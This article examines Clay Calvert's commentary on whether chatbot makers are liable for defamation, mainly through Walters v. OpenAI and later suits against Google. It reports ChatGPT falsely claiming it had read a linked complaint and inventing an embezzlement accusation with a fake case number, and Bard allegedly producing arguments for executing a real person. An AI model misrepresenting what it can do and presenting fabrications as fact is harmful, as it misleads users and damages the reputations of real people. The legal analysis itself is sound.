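# Clay Calvert on AI chatbots, hallucinations and defamation liability

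## Calvert, the law of defamation and the Walters case

Clay Calvert is an American media-law scholar who has written since 2023 about whether a company can be liable for defamation when its AI chatbot produces a damaging falsehood about a real person. Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and is communicated to another person; libel is its written form. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT generate text by predicting which words come next, and some of what they generate is false but reads just like the rest. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. Calvert developed his views mainly through one lawsuit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge decided in OpenAI's favor in May 2025.

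Calvert taught at the University of Florida and directed its Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project until he retired in 2022, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *Clay Calvert* (2017, since updated). He has a law degree and a Stanford doctorate in communication, and he co-wrote *Mass Media Law*, an undergraduate textbook now in its 2026 release. His faculty profile, the University of Florida's *Clay Calvert*, lists more than 150 law journal articles. One from 2020 is about how defamation law encourages talk-show hosts to exaggerate, and one from 2016 is about broadcasters who repeat a libel live on air. Since June 2023 he has been a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, and by August 2026 he had written more than 150 columns for it. These are short commentaries for a general audience, so he states positions in them more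 often than he defends them at length.

Four of the columns deal with chatbot defamation. Calvert first examined the Walters suit in August 2023. On January 8, 2025, a week before a scheduled hearing on OpenAI's motion to end the case, Calvert (2025), in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, asked whether suing a company like OpenAI is futile. On June 18, 2025, after OpenAI had won, he argued in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) that the result serves the public. He returned to the liability of chatbot companies in September 2026, two months after a Delaware judge let a similar suit against Google proceed. The two 2025 columns are in tension, because in January Calvert objected that a business that escapes liability has no incentive to improve its product, while in June he praised the ruling for giving companies like OpenAI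 that incentive.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation in the United States is mostly state law, within limits that the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. The elements in Georgia are typical. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists four:

1. a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff;
2. an unprivileged communication of that statement to a third party;
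3. fault on the defendant's part, amounting to at least negligence;
4. harm, or a statement of a kind that the law treats as harmful without proof.

The statement must be one of fact, which excludes jokes and fiction that no reasonable reader would take literally. The second element, publication, requires only one recipient, so a private exchange between a chatbot and a single user can satisfy it in principle, though scholars and litigants disagree about whether the company is the publisher. A plaintiff ordinarily also has to show a specific loss, but courts presume harm to reputation in cases of libel per se, which covers accusations of crime and professional misconduct.

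Fault is the element of defamation that varies most from plaintiff to plaintiff. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over errors in a civil-rights advertisement. The Supreme Court held that a public official cannot recover for a falsehood about official conduct without proving actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was subjectively aware that it was probably false; it does not require spite. The Court soon extended the rule to public figures, meaning prominent people who hold no office.

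In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a case about a magazine that had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist, the Court declined to make private individuals meet the same test. States may let them win on a lesser showing such as negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable publisher would take, but may not impose liability without fault. The Court reasoned partly that public figures can usually use the media to answer a lie, and that most of them have sought attention and the scrutiny that comes with it. *Gertz* also recognized limited-purpose public figures, who count as public only for a particular controversy.

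*Gertz* limits damages as well as setting rules on fault. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, summarized the rules in The Volokh Conspiracy's *First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (2023). When the speech concerns a matter of public interest, any plaintiff can win by proving actual malice. Only a private figure can win without proving it, and must then prove both negligence and actual damages, such as a lost job or lost business.

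### The exchange of May 3, 2023

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the fullest account of what ChatGPT produced about Mark Walters. OpenAI wrote it to win the case, but it cites the chat logs and sworn testimony line by line, and the judge's narrative, as Calvert quotes it, follows the same sequence of events.

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and sat on SAF's board. He had received a press release about the suit with a link to the complaint, so he knew roughly what it alleged. Walters, a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade, hosted two nationally syndicated radio programs on gun rights and had nothing to do with SAF's suit.

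Riehl began by pasting sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asking for a summary, which was accurate. He then opened a new session, pasted in only the web address of the complaint, and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. Within a second, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents. Riehl entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT stated that it had reviewed the document and gave a summary. The summary described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF, and did not mention the attorney general. Riehl asked whether ChatGPT could read the link and pasted it a third time. ChatGPT replied that it could, and now named Mark Walters as the embezzler.

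The two sessions differed because the prompt in the first contained the words of the complaint, and language models are fairly good at condensing text that a user supplies. In the second, the model had little more than the characters of a web address to work from. The version Riehl was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not open the link and had limited knowledge of anything after 2021, but it still generated a plausible lawsuit.

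Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters and then for the whole complaint, and it made up both, with a case number on the complaint. *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* (Clements, 2025) reports that Walters later told the *Epoch Times* it looked official enough to fool a reader who knew court papers. Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number turned out to belong to an unrelated case. When he asked for news coverage, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, some twenty months before SAF filed anything. He then called Alan Gottlieb, SAF's founder and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was pure fabrication. According to the judge, Riehl knew within about an hour and a half that the output was false. He never published it. The next day he and Walters each re-entered the same prompts and could not get ChatGPT to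 repeat the claim.

How far Riehl believed ChatGPT's answers, if at all, is less clear than OpenAI's lawyers suggested in their brief. They stressed his testimony that he knew at once that the answers misdescribed the Ferguson complaint. But he also testified, as they conceded in a footnote, that for a time he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. His web search and his call to Gottlieb are consistent with both that suspicion and OpenAI's portrayal of him as an experienced user who checked everything.

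### From complaint to judgment

Walters sued in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, on June 5, 2023. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, calls it the first case of its kind against an AI developer, and Calvert quotes that description. Volokh wrote the next day that libel suits over AI output were viable in principle but that this one would be hard to maintain. He reasoned that Walters had apparently not told OpenAI about the falsehood and asked it to stop, so he would struggle to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false, and that nothing in the complaint suggested Walters had lost anything.

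OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which sent it back. In November 2023, the company asked the Gwinnett judge, Tracie Cason, to dismiss it. Brown and Hummel (2024) report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that OpenAI argued that Riehl knew the output was false and that its terms of use warned of such errors. Cason denied the motion on January 11, 2024, in a one-page order that gives no reasons, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (Cason, 2024). Brown and Hummel took the order as a reminder to companies that hallucinations may bring liability. It supports little more than that, because a judge at that stage considers only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, could amount to a claim.

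The parties then exchanged documents and took sworn testimony, and the testimony weakened Walters's case. In November 2024 OpenAI moved for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. Cason granted the motion on May 19, 2025, on three grounds, each sufficient by itself. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, having seen the same warnings, could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. She also held that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he had to show actual malice because he was at least a limited-purpose public figure. Finally, she held that he could not recover any damages.

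### Why Walters could recover nothing

Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the order, explains why Walters could not recover any of the three types of damages he might have sought.

Actual damages compensate for a real loss, and Walters agreed at his deposition that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Nobody had suggested to him that they believed the embezzlement story, and the only person who had received it from ChatGPT, a friend, found out the same day that it was untrue. OpenAI's lawyers also produced text messages in which Walters told friends how much media attention the lawsuit had brought him.

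Under Georgia law, a defamation plaintiff can recover punitive damages only after asking for a correction or retraction. Walters had not asked for one, and OpenAI learned of the error from the lawsuit.

The remaining issue was presumed damages, for which Walters had a respectable argument. A false accusation of embezzlement is a standard example of libel per se, so he argued in his brief that he did not need to prove any loss. Cason treated the presumption of damages as rebuttable and held that Walters's own admission had rebutted it. She also gave a constitutional reason, which follows from *Gertz*. Because the output related to a matter of public concern, Walters had to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages, and he had not done so.

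This is the least controversial part of the ruling. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm in July 2026, expects that a claimant with similar facts might also fail in England, where a statute requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader disbelieved the statement. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote on his blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that Walters should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

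In his June 2025 column for AEI, Calvert mentions damages only in passing. He says that Walters lost for two reasons "beyond damages-related problems," the warnings and the fault standards, and he bases his policy argument on those two. That is reasonable for a writer interested in what the law should encourage, since the damages ruling depends so heavily on Walters's candor at his deposition. But it leaves out that OpenAI would have won on damages alone, which affects how much weight the other two holdings deserve. Goldman thinks that a case this weak gives only limited insight into when the makers of such systems might be liable. That seems right, because Cason never had to decide what happens when a hallucination really injures someone.

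The law firm Haynes Boone describes a suit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, alleges that customers left after an AI system falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. If the company can prove this, the damages ground of *Walters* will not help the defendant, and the outcome will depend on the questions that Calvert considers central.

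### How much authority the ruling has

Cason's decision settled the dispute between Walters and OpenAI, but because she sits on a trial court, no other judge has to follow it, in Georgia or elsewhere. Another court may adopt her reasoning if it finds it persuasive. A decision by Georgia's Court of Appeals would have bound trial judges throughout the state, but Walters told Clements that he chose not to appeal because he lacked the resources for a long fight.

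The word "precedent-setting" in the headline of Calvert's June column is wrong in the strict legal sense. In the column itself, he writes more carefully that the odds of beating the maker of a chatbot in a libel case are slim, "especially if" the Georgia ruling is correct, which allows that it may not be. The law firm Haynes Boone calls *Walters* the first known American decision on defamation by AI with thorough reasoning, but adds that its facts are unlikely to recur. The firm lists facts that would change the analysis, such as many people receiving the output, a recipient believing it, or the company doing nothing after the victim notifies it.

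At least one other trial court has let a claim of this type proceed. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue his suit against Google over output from its Bard chatbot that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Adams described the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law." Her ruling does not contradict Cason's, because it only lets the suit continue, and Walters's suit reached the same stage in January 2024.

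## Whether warnings stop chatbot output from being a statement of fact

OpenAI won on three grounds, and the one about warnings could protect developers from the most plaintiffs. A business that has lost customers can prove damages, and a private individual can often win without proving actual malice, but nobody can win a libel case over words that aren't a statement of fact. OpenAI argued that its warnings that ChatGPT's output may be false kept the output about Walters from being a statement of fact.

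### The argument as Calvert reconstructs it

In January 2025, four months before the ruling, Calvert explained OpenAI's reasoning to his readers. Its steps are these:

1. A libel plaintiff must show a false assertion of fact.
2. Whether a passage asserts a fact depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it.
3. A reasonable reader who has seen repeated warnings that a chatbot produces falsehoods does not take its output as fact.
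4. OpenAI gives ChatGPT's users such warnings.

If all of this is true, Walters had no claim, and neither does anyone else defamed in ChatGPT's output to a user who has seen the warnings. Calvert calls this the "we-warned-you argument" and sums it up as saying that users should treat the output as fiction. He predicted that if Cason and other judges accepted it, suits against generative AI companies would be "impossible to win" as long as the companies gave plenty of warnings. He was describing OpenAI's position there and did not say whether he found its logic sound.

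OpenAI's brief cited the warnings it had given users in the announcement that launched ChatGPT, a notice at sign-up or login, the terms of use, and a line under the text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Riehl had accepted the terms twice, the second time on May 3 itself, when he bought a subscription.

A warning is much less certain to stop readers from taking the output as a statement of fact. It makes them less confident that a sentence is true, but they may still read the sentence as a claim about the world. If an unreliable colleague tells someone that the office is closed tomorrow, that person will probably check, because the colleague has made a factual claim.

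OpenAI's lawyers cited several decisions in which cautious wording had defeated a libel claim. Walters replied that none of them involved a generic disclaimer attached to a flat statement of fact. In one, a company had given its opinion that an opponent's lawsuit was a device to avoid payment. In another, a critic had predicted that an adverse audit "should prove" fraud. These defendants had hedged the disputed statements themselves, whereas ChatGPT accused Walters without qualification and the warning appeared elsewhere on the screen. Walters's reply is mostly convincing, though OpenAI said the defendant in the audit case had also disclaimed the accuracy of everything in its report.

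### The Falwell comparison

Calvert illustrates the argument with a libel claim that the Reverend Jerry Falwell lost against *Hustler* magazine. *Hustler* had published a parody advertisement suggesting that Falwell preached while drunk and had had sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected the libel claim because it found that no reasonable reader would have understood the parody as asserting facts about him. It awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

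The case illustrates the rule that context can keep a literally false sentence from being a factual claim, but it is a poor match for a chatbot. *Hustler* also printed a small-type disclaimer that the ad was not to be taken seriously, but that disclaimer identified the ad as a parody, and the outlandish content confirmed it. Parody works only if readers see that it is untrue, while a summary of a lawsuit is useless if readers have to treat it as invented. Walters made much the same point when he argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that "research tools are not works of fiction."

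Calvert made the comparison with Falwell himself, but OpenAI drew on similar cases. It quoted Georgia's test from a suit the wrestler Hulk Hogan brought over a tirade at a wrestling show. The test is whether a reader could reasonably understand the words as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff." The Georgia court in that case had discussed a federal ruling about an outlandish short story in *Penthouse*. The statements in those cases were part of a performance or a story.

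Walters had a Georgia precedent that was closer to his own situation. In *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), a woman sued over a character in a novel. The state's Court of Appeals held that the test is whether readers could reasonably take the passage, in context, as describing real facts about her, even if the book is labeled fiction. It is hard to see why a notice that a research tool "may produce inaccurate information" should guarantee protection when the word "novel" on a cover does not.

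### Volokh's objection and the neighborhood gossip

Eugene Volokh had made the general case against disclaimers in 2023, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*. He first argued from contract law that a user who accepts the terms of use may give up some of his own rights against OpenAI, but cannot give up the rights of a third person defamed by the output.

He then considered whether a statement still counts as one of fact when readers have been warned that it may be wrong. A newspaper that says its research shows John Smith is a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that this might be inaccurate. A general warning on its front page would protect it even less. Under the rule on republication, people who repeat a defamatory charge are liable even if they call it a rumor. According to the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, they can be liable even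 if they say they do not believe the charge.

Volokh's best evidence is that some courts have created narrow privileges for repeating doubtful claims. Some let the press report a prominent organization's serious charges against a public figure, even when the reporter doubts them. Some let a person pass on a rumor to a friend whom it concerns, such as an employer whose employee may be a thief. Courts would not have needed these privileges if admitting doubt were enough to avoid liability.

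Volokh accepts that a label may stop a text from being a statement of fact if it really marks the text as fiction or parody, which is consistent with Falwell's case. But he observes that companies advertise their chatbots as generally reliable, while acknowledging some risk of error, and do not market them as fiction generators because that would be a poor business model.

Walters made the same objection more colorfully. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) opened with his description of OpenAI as "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip," who admits that the story may be false and then tells it anyway. He had used a version of the line a year earlier, when OpenAI was asking Cason to dismiss the case.

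The comparison seems right when the warning is general, but it is weaker when the speaker has just admitted to having no basis for the story. People listen to gossips because they assume the gossip heard the story somewhere, and they trust a newspaper's "our research" because they assume a reporter did some. A chatbot's statement that it cannot open the document it is about to summarize undermines that assumption in a way that a standing notice about possible errors does not.

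### What Cason decided

Cason relied on both general and session-specific warnings, so her ruling is narrower than the rule Calvert had described in January. According to Calvert's June column for AEI, she found that Riehl had received OpenAI's general disclaimers, and she pointed to the chatbot's replies in his session about its lack of internet access and its knowledge cutoff. In her order, as quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, she also considered Riehl's past experience of "flat-out fictional" responses. She concluded that a reasonable user like him would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it."

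OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags," according to the ABA Journal. But the contradictions help Walters as well as OpenAI, because Riehl testified that he disbelieved the reply about internet access after later replies convincingly contradicted it. The reply about the knowledge cutoff came only after the accusation. Cason could still consider it because the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection," a phrase from her order quoted in *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Under that approach, a court considers what a reader would make of the whole session.

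Riehl's reaction was mixed. He called the output "very convincing" at his deposition and said that at one point he was "clearly suspecting" Walters. His business partner, Brian Johnson, agreed that the story could be true and suggested asking SAF's founder. This testimony matters less under Cason's formulation, because Riehl checked before he accepted anything. But people check only what they take to be a factual claim, and no reader of *Hustler* needed to call anyone to find out whether the ad was true.

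Volokh's *The First Stab Theory*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, offers a better defense of the idea that output which calls for checking should not count as libel. He thinks the strongest argument for protecting AI companies may be that the output is a tentative analysis, a useful first stab at a user's research. This describes Riehl's situation fairly well, because he had the real complaint and, as a board member, knew that Walters had never been SAF's treasurer. It does not describe the situation of a user who has no other information and no particular reason to look for any.

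OpenAI also gave Cason a way to rule in its favor without deciding what effect warnings have in general. It cited Georgia cases holding that a statement is not defamatory if its recipients did not believe it. Calvert leaves this argument out of his January reconstruction. Goldman reads Cason as having accepted it, summarizing the ruling as finding that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. If Goldman is right, the holding depends heavily on Riehl and has little bearing on cases where an ordinary user has seen the same disclaimers.

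Goldman is therefore cautious about how far the ruling reaches. He thinks a user's knowledge of hallucinations may make a court less likely to find the output defamatory. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of litigation is moot. Calvert made the same conditional prediction in January, but Cason's ruling does not establish that disclaimers are enough.

### Calvert's approval, and his earlier view of talk shows

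In June, Calvert accurately describes Cason's combination of "warnings and red flags", but his policy argument is mostly about the warnings. He writes that the outcome encourages companies to be transparent about their products' problems. He cites OpenAI's terms, in which the company by then told users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth" and said they "must evaluate" it for accuracy.

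This is plausible up to a point. A company that feared its admissions of error would count against it in court might make fewer of them. But OpenAI had warned users since ChatGPT's launch, long before any judge counted the warnings in its favor, and adding a sentence to the terms of use takes almost no effort. A general warning also doesn't identify which of the chatbot's statements is false. Readers need that information, and it would protect the person the statement is about. Cason also cited disclaimers as evidence that OpenAI had taken care, but that concerns fault.

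Calvert had been more suspicious of a similar defense five years earlier. *Privileging Opinion, Denigrating Discourse* (Calvert, 2020) criticized how television hosts could disparage people and then argue that no one would take their remarks as fact. He wrote that the more a host cultivates a reputation for bluster, the better the host's chances in a defamation suit. The article centers on two 2020 rulings in which federal judges dismissed claims over remarks by Tucker Carlson of Fox News and Rachel Maddow of MSNBC. OpenAI cited the Maddow case, in which an appeals court had since affirmed the dismissal, to support its own motion against Walters.

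In 2020 Calvert wanted courts to consider news talk shows program by program, instead of presuming that the whole genre is protected opinion. For chatbots, courts would similarly examine the particular exchange, roughly as Cason did with Riehl's session. Presuming that chatbot output is never a statement of fact because everyone knows it contains errors would repeat the mistake Calvert saw in the talk-show cases, because it would make a reputation for unreliability a legal advantage.

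He does not mention the article in either 2025 column, though he could point to a difference between the hosts and OpenAI. A host exaggerates on purpose, whereas OpenAI would prefer ChatGPT not to hallucinate and its warnings are honest. That is a reason to think better of OpenAI than of the hosts, but it doesn't affect whether a reader takes a given sentence as fact.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

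Whether general warnings are enough matters a great deal in a pending case. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI generates in response to searches. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, reproduces several of these summaries, including one that cited "recent news reports" for the attorney general's supposed lawsuit.

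The summary linked to four sources. According to the complaint, none of them reported such a lawsuit, and two didn't mention Wolf River at all. One of those two was the attorney general's 2022 announcement of a suit against other solar businesses, and the other was a local news story about it. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit," and following these suggestions produced other versions of the claim. In one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022, and in another, the suit was filed in March 2024.

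Wolf River's sales representatives noticed the cancellations late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The complaint says one customer ended a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had said the story was false. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Volokh calls the case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses.

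Suppose Google can show that a notice about possible mistakes accompanied each summary. Under the broad argument that Calvert described in January, Wolf River's customers would not have read a statement of fact, so the company would lose at the first step, however many lost contracts it could prove. But it is very hard to accept that people who gave up contracts because of what they read had not read a statement of fact.

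Cason's reasoning would probably lead to a different result. A homeowner comparing installers is not a board member and does not have a copy of the real complaint, and the quoted text contains nothing like an admission that the system could not read its sources. The summary also cited sources, which makes a statement look more factual. Google could answer that the links made the summary easy to check, but a homeowner with doubts about an installer can hire someone else more easily than read four web pages.

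Calvert does not discuss Wolf River in his 2025 columns, and the courts had not reached the issue of warnings as of the latest news reports on the case. Google moved the suit to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline, counted from when Google received a letter from Wolf River claiming $24.7 million in damages.

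A similar suit by James Keene has moved further. Keene, whose story was dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia," although the Wikipedia article did not say so. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

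Both plaintiffs complain of false statements that came with a source. Chatbots now commonly search the web and cite pages, so a user today is less likely than Riehl was to see a reply saying that the system cannot open a link. Without such replies, a developer has to rely on its general disclaimers, the part of its defense most vulnerable to Volokh's objection.

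## Negligence and actual malice when a machine writes the words

A plaintiff who convinces a court that chatbot output is a statement of fact still has to prove fault. The fault rules come from cases about reporters and editors, who choose what to print. Nobody at OpenAI chose to call Walters an embezzler, so Cason had to decide which human conduct to examine. She considered how OpenAI designed and released ChatGPT for negligence, and what its staff knew about the output Riehl received for actual malice.

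### Reasonable care and strict liability

Cason found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Cason cited the company's "industry-leading efforts" to make ChatGPT's output match what users intend, which reduces hallucination, and its "robust and recurrent warnings" that hallucinations might occur.

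The description "industry-leading" came from OpenAI's expert, and Walters did not try to rebut it. Excerpts from the order on Eric Goldman's blog show that he also offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. Georgia measures negligence against the skill and care that members of the defendant's profession normally exercise. Without evidence from Walters, Cason had little to rely on except what OpenAI's expert told her.

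Warnings can reasonably count as a form of care up to a point, because they protect the person defamed only if readers check the output, as Riehl did, before they believe or repeat it.

Walters mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took." That would be strict liability, which *Gertz* forbids in defamation cases. Cason also pointed out that Walters had found no case holding a publisher negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Newspaper editors know that some future articles will contain errors, but it isn't negligent to keep publishing for that reason alone.

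She was right about this, but her argument shows only that knowing about errors in general isn't negligence. It leaves open how much care is enough. Goldman worries about measuring care by industry practice because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet. Smaller companies may struggle to keep up. He also expects expensive disputes over what the industry is and whether a defendant should have adopted newer methods.

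Calvert is more positive about the negligence ruling. In his June 2025 column for AEI, he writes that it encourages all generative AI companies to make similar efforts to reduce falsehoods. That partly answers his January objection about incentives. But if the standard is what leading companies already do, the ruling puts most pressure on the companies that lag behind and very little on OpenAI.

### The New York University clinic's alternative

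Five months before the ruling, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) proposed a more demanding test to Cason in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which they wrote for a New York University law school clinic in support of neither side. They agreed that releasing a fallible chatbot can't be negligent in itself. If it were, every release would be negligent, since many computer scientists think developers can reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them.

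They proposed borrowing a test from product liability, the law on injuries caused by defective goods. The plaintiff would have to identify a feasible alternative design that would have prevented the falsehood. Under Georgia law, such a design must have been "a marketable reality and technologically feasible" when the manufacturer designed the product. Competitors' practices at the time are important evidence.

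One of their examples is a method OpenAI announced in 2024 with its o1 model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Nobody could fault OpenAI for not including it in the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but a developer that omitted such a technique after it became standard would have a weaker defense. Musser and colleagues compare this to a publisher ignoring its profession's customs for checking a story, which courts already treat as relevant to negligence.

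The clinic's proposal also covers what a company does after release, when it is in a position like that of an employer supervising staff. The company can filter out harmful content, including specific claims about specific people, and cut off users who abuse the service. A court might find the company negligent if it could have controlled the output in these ways but didn't.

Walters might well have lost under this test too. Musser and colleagues doubted that OpenAI could have prevented the output about him. But ChatGPT had at first replied, correctly, that it could not open links, and OpenAI could perhaps have made it give that reply whenever a message contained only a web address. An expert would have to judge whether that was practical in 2023, and Walters offered no evidence on it.

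The clinic's test is still better than asking whether a company's overall effort was impressive, because a company can spend heavily on accuracy and neglect a cheap fix for a known problem. But the test would be expensive for plaintiffs, who would often need an expert and access to the developer's records. Musser and colleagues concede that plaintiffs would often need an expert, but reply that this is often true in ordinary defamation cases too.

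### Whose state of mind counts

Public figures like Walters have to prove actual malice, which depends on what the defendant knew or suspected. OpenAI argued that nobody at the company knew of the output before Riehl saw it. OpenAI also pointed out that a computer produced the words, which Calvert, writing in January 2025, called "an even bigger problem" for plaintiffs. To explain the problem, he quoted Professor Nina Brown, who observes that "even the most sophisticated chatbots lack mental states." She writes that they cannot be careless or reckless and probably cannot know that information is false.

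Brown's point means that a chatbot cannot have actual malice, but the defendant is the company, whose employees can have knowledge. Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) proposes approaching chatbot defamation through product liability, and the clinic cites it in support of its design test.

It is harder to say whose state of mind at the company counts. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Earlier *Times* stories cast doubt on the advertisement at issue, but the employees who approved it did not know of them, so the stories did not prove actual malice. OpenAI inferred that Walters had to identify an employee who had drafted, reviewed or at least known about the output.

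Musser and colleagues objected that no employee ever does this with a chatbot, so on OpenAI's reading no public figure could win. They argued that the people who design or monitor the system can be responsible for what it produces. Their example is a developer that deliberately trains a model on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for conspiracy theories about Hillary Clinton, knowing that the posts contain damaging falsehoods about her.

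Cason did not need to settle this because she held that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false. Calvert explained in June that the ruling distinguishes the possibility of a mistake by OpenAI from awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false.

She also relied on OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors, and Goldman takes her to imply that such efforts always rule out actual malice. If she meant that, she was wrong, because a newspaper with an excellent fact-checking department still acts with actual malice if its editor prints a story he knows is false.

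### A 2% error rate and a 90% error rate

A hypothetical example shows why Cason's distinction makes sense and where it becomes difficult. Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on 100,000 requests and finds false statements in 2,000 answers, an error rate of 2%. In 1,000 of the requests, the user asked for a summary of a web page that the chatbot could not open, and the chatbot made up a false summary 900 times, or 90%. The other 99,000 requests produced 1,100 false answers, or about 1.1%.

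An employee who knows only the 2% figure knows the chatbot will produce falsehoods but has good reason to think any particular answer is true, which is the situation Cason described. An employee who has seen the 90% figure should expect the next summary of an unopened page to be false without reading it.

It isn't clear whether the second employee's knowledge would amount to actual malice. This employee has a way of knowing that the output will probably be false, which fits one of Cason's phrases, but has never seen "the specific challenged output itself" and doesn't know whether it will mention a real person, let alone accuse one of embezzlement. A court would also have to decide whether a tester's knowledge of the figure is enough, or whether the managers who kept the feature running had to know it too.

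The actual malice standard can also discourage developers from running the test. A developer that doesn't run it won't learn about the 90%, and failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. Negligence law handles this better because liability depends on what the developer should have found out, but public figures have to prove more than negligence.

Riehl's request was of the second type because he gave ChatGPT a link it could not open. Walters had no evidence of how often ChatGPT made things up in that situation, or that anyone at OpenAI knew.

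### When the developer has been told

Calvert wrote in January 2025 that if courts accepted OpenAI's argument, public figures would never win "unless OpenAI officials previously had been alerted to a specific falsity" and had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from repeating it. He doesn't discuss this exception further in that column or return to it in June, but it probably gives public figures their best chance of winning.

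Musser and colleagues had set out the reasoning a month earlier. An Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been convicted of bribery, and OpenAI responded by filtering out the claim. They asked Cason to imagine that OpenAI had refused. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper that had declined to listen to tapes that would have undermined its story. By analogy, a developer would be at fault if it had credible notice that a particular repeated output was false and defamatory and could have filtered it out but did not.

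OpenAI's focus on whether staff monitor outputs in real time would be hard to defend. Wang and Musser, who co-wrote the brief, point out in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* that it could leave people without a remedy even when the company is "perfectly aware" that its chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation.

The word "credible" matters because people also complain about true statements, and a developer that deleted everything they disputed would suppress a lot of accurate information. But many hallucinations are easy to check, for example when the system attributes a claim to a source that doesn't contain it.

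Keene's suit against Google could test the exception on unusually simple facts. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that the false claim about a life sentence, which Google displayed in May 2025, appeared again in June 2026 in an AI Overview that also said he was in Butner, North Carolina. His suit reached federal court in September 2025. If the allegations are true, Google was still displaying the falsehood about nine months after it had begun defending a lawsuit over it. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on the case in October 2026.

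### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck also relies on notice, but the facts he alleges are more complicated. Adams (2026) recounts them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist and would produce arguments for executing him when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day and they corresponded by email. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini, and Starbuck posted another complaint, tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed him on X. Two days later, the first employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation.

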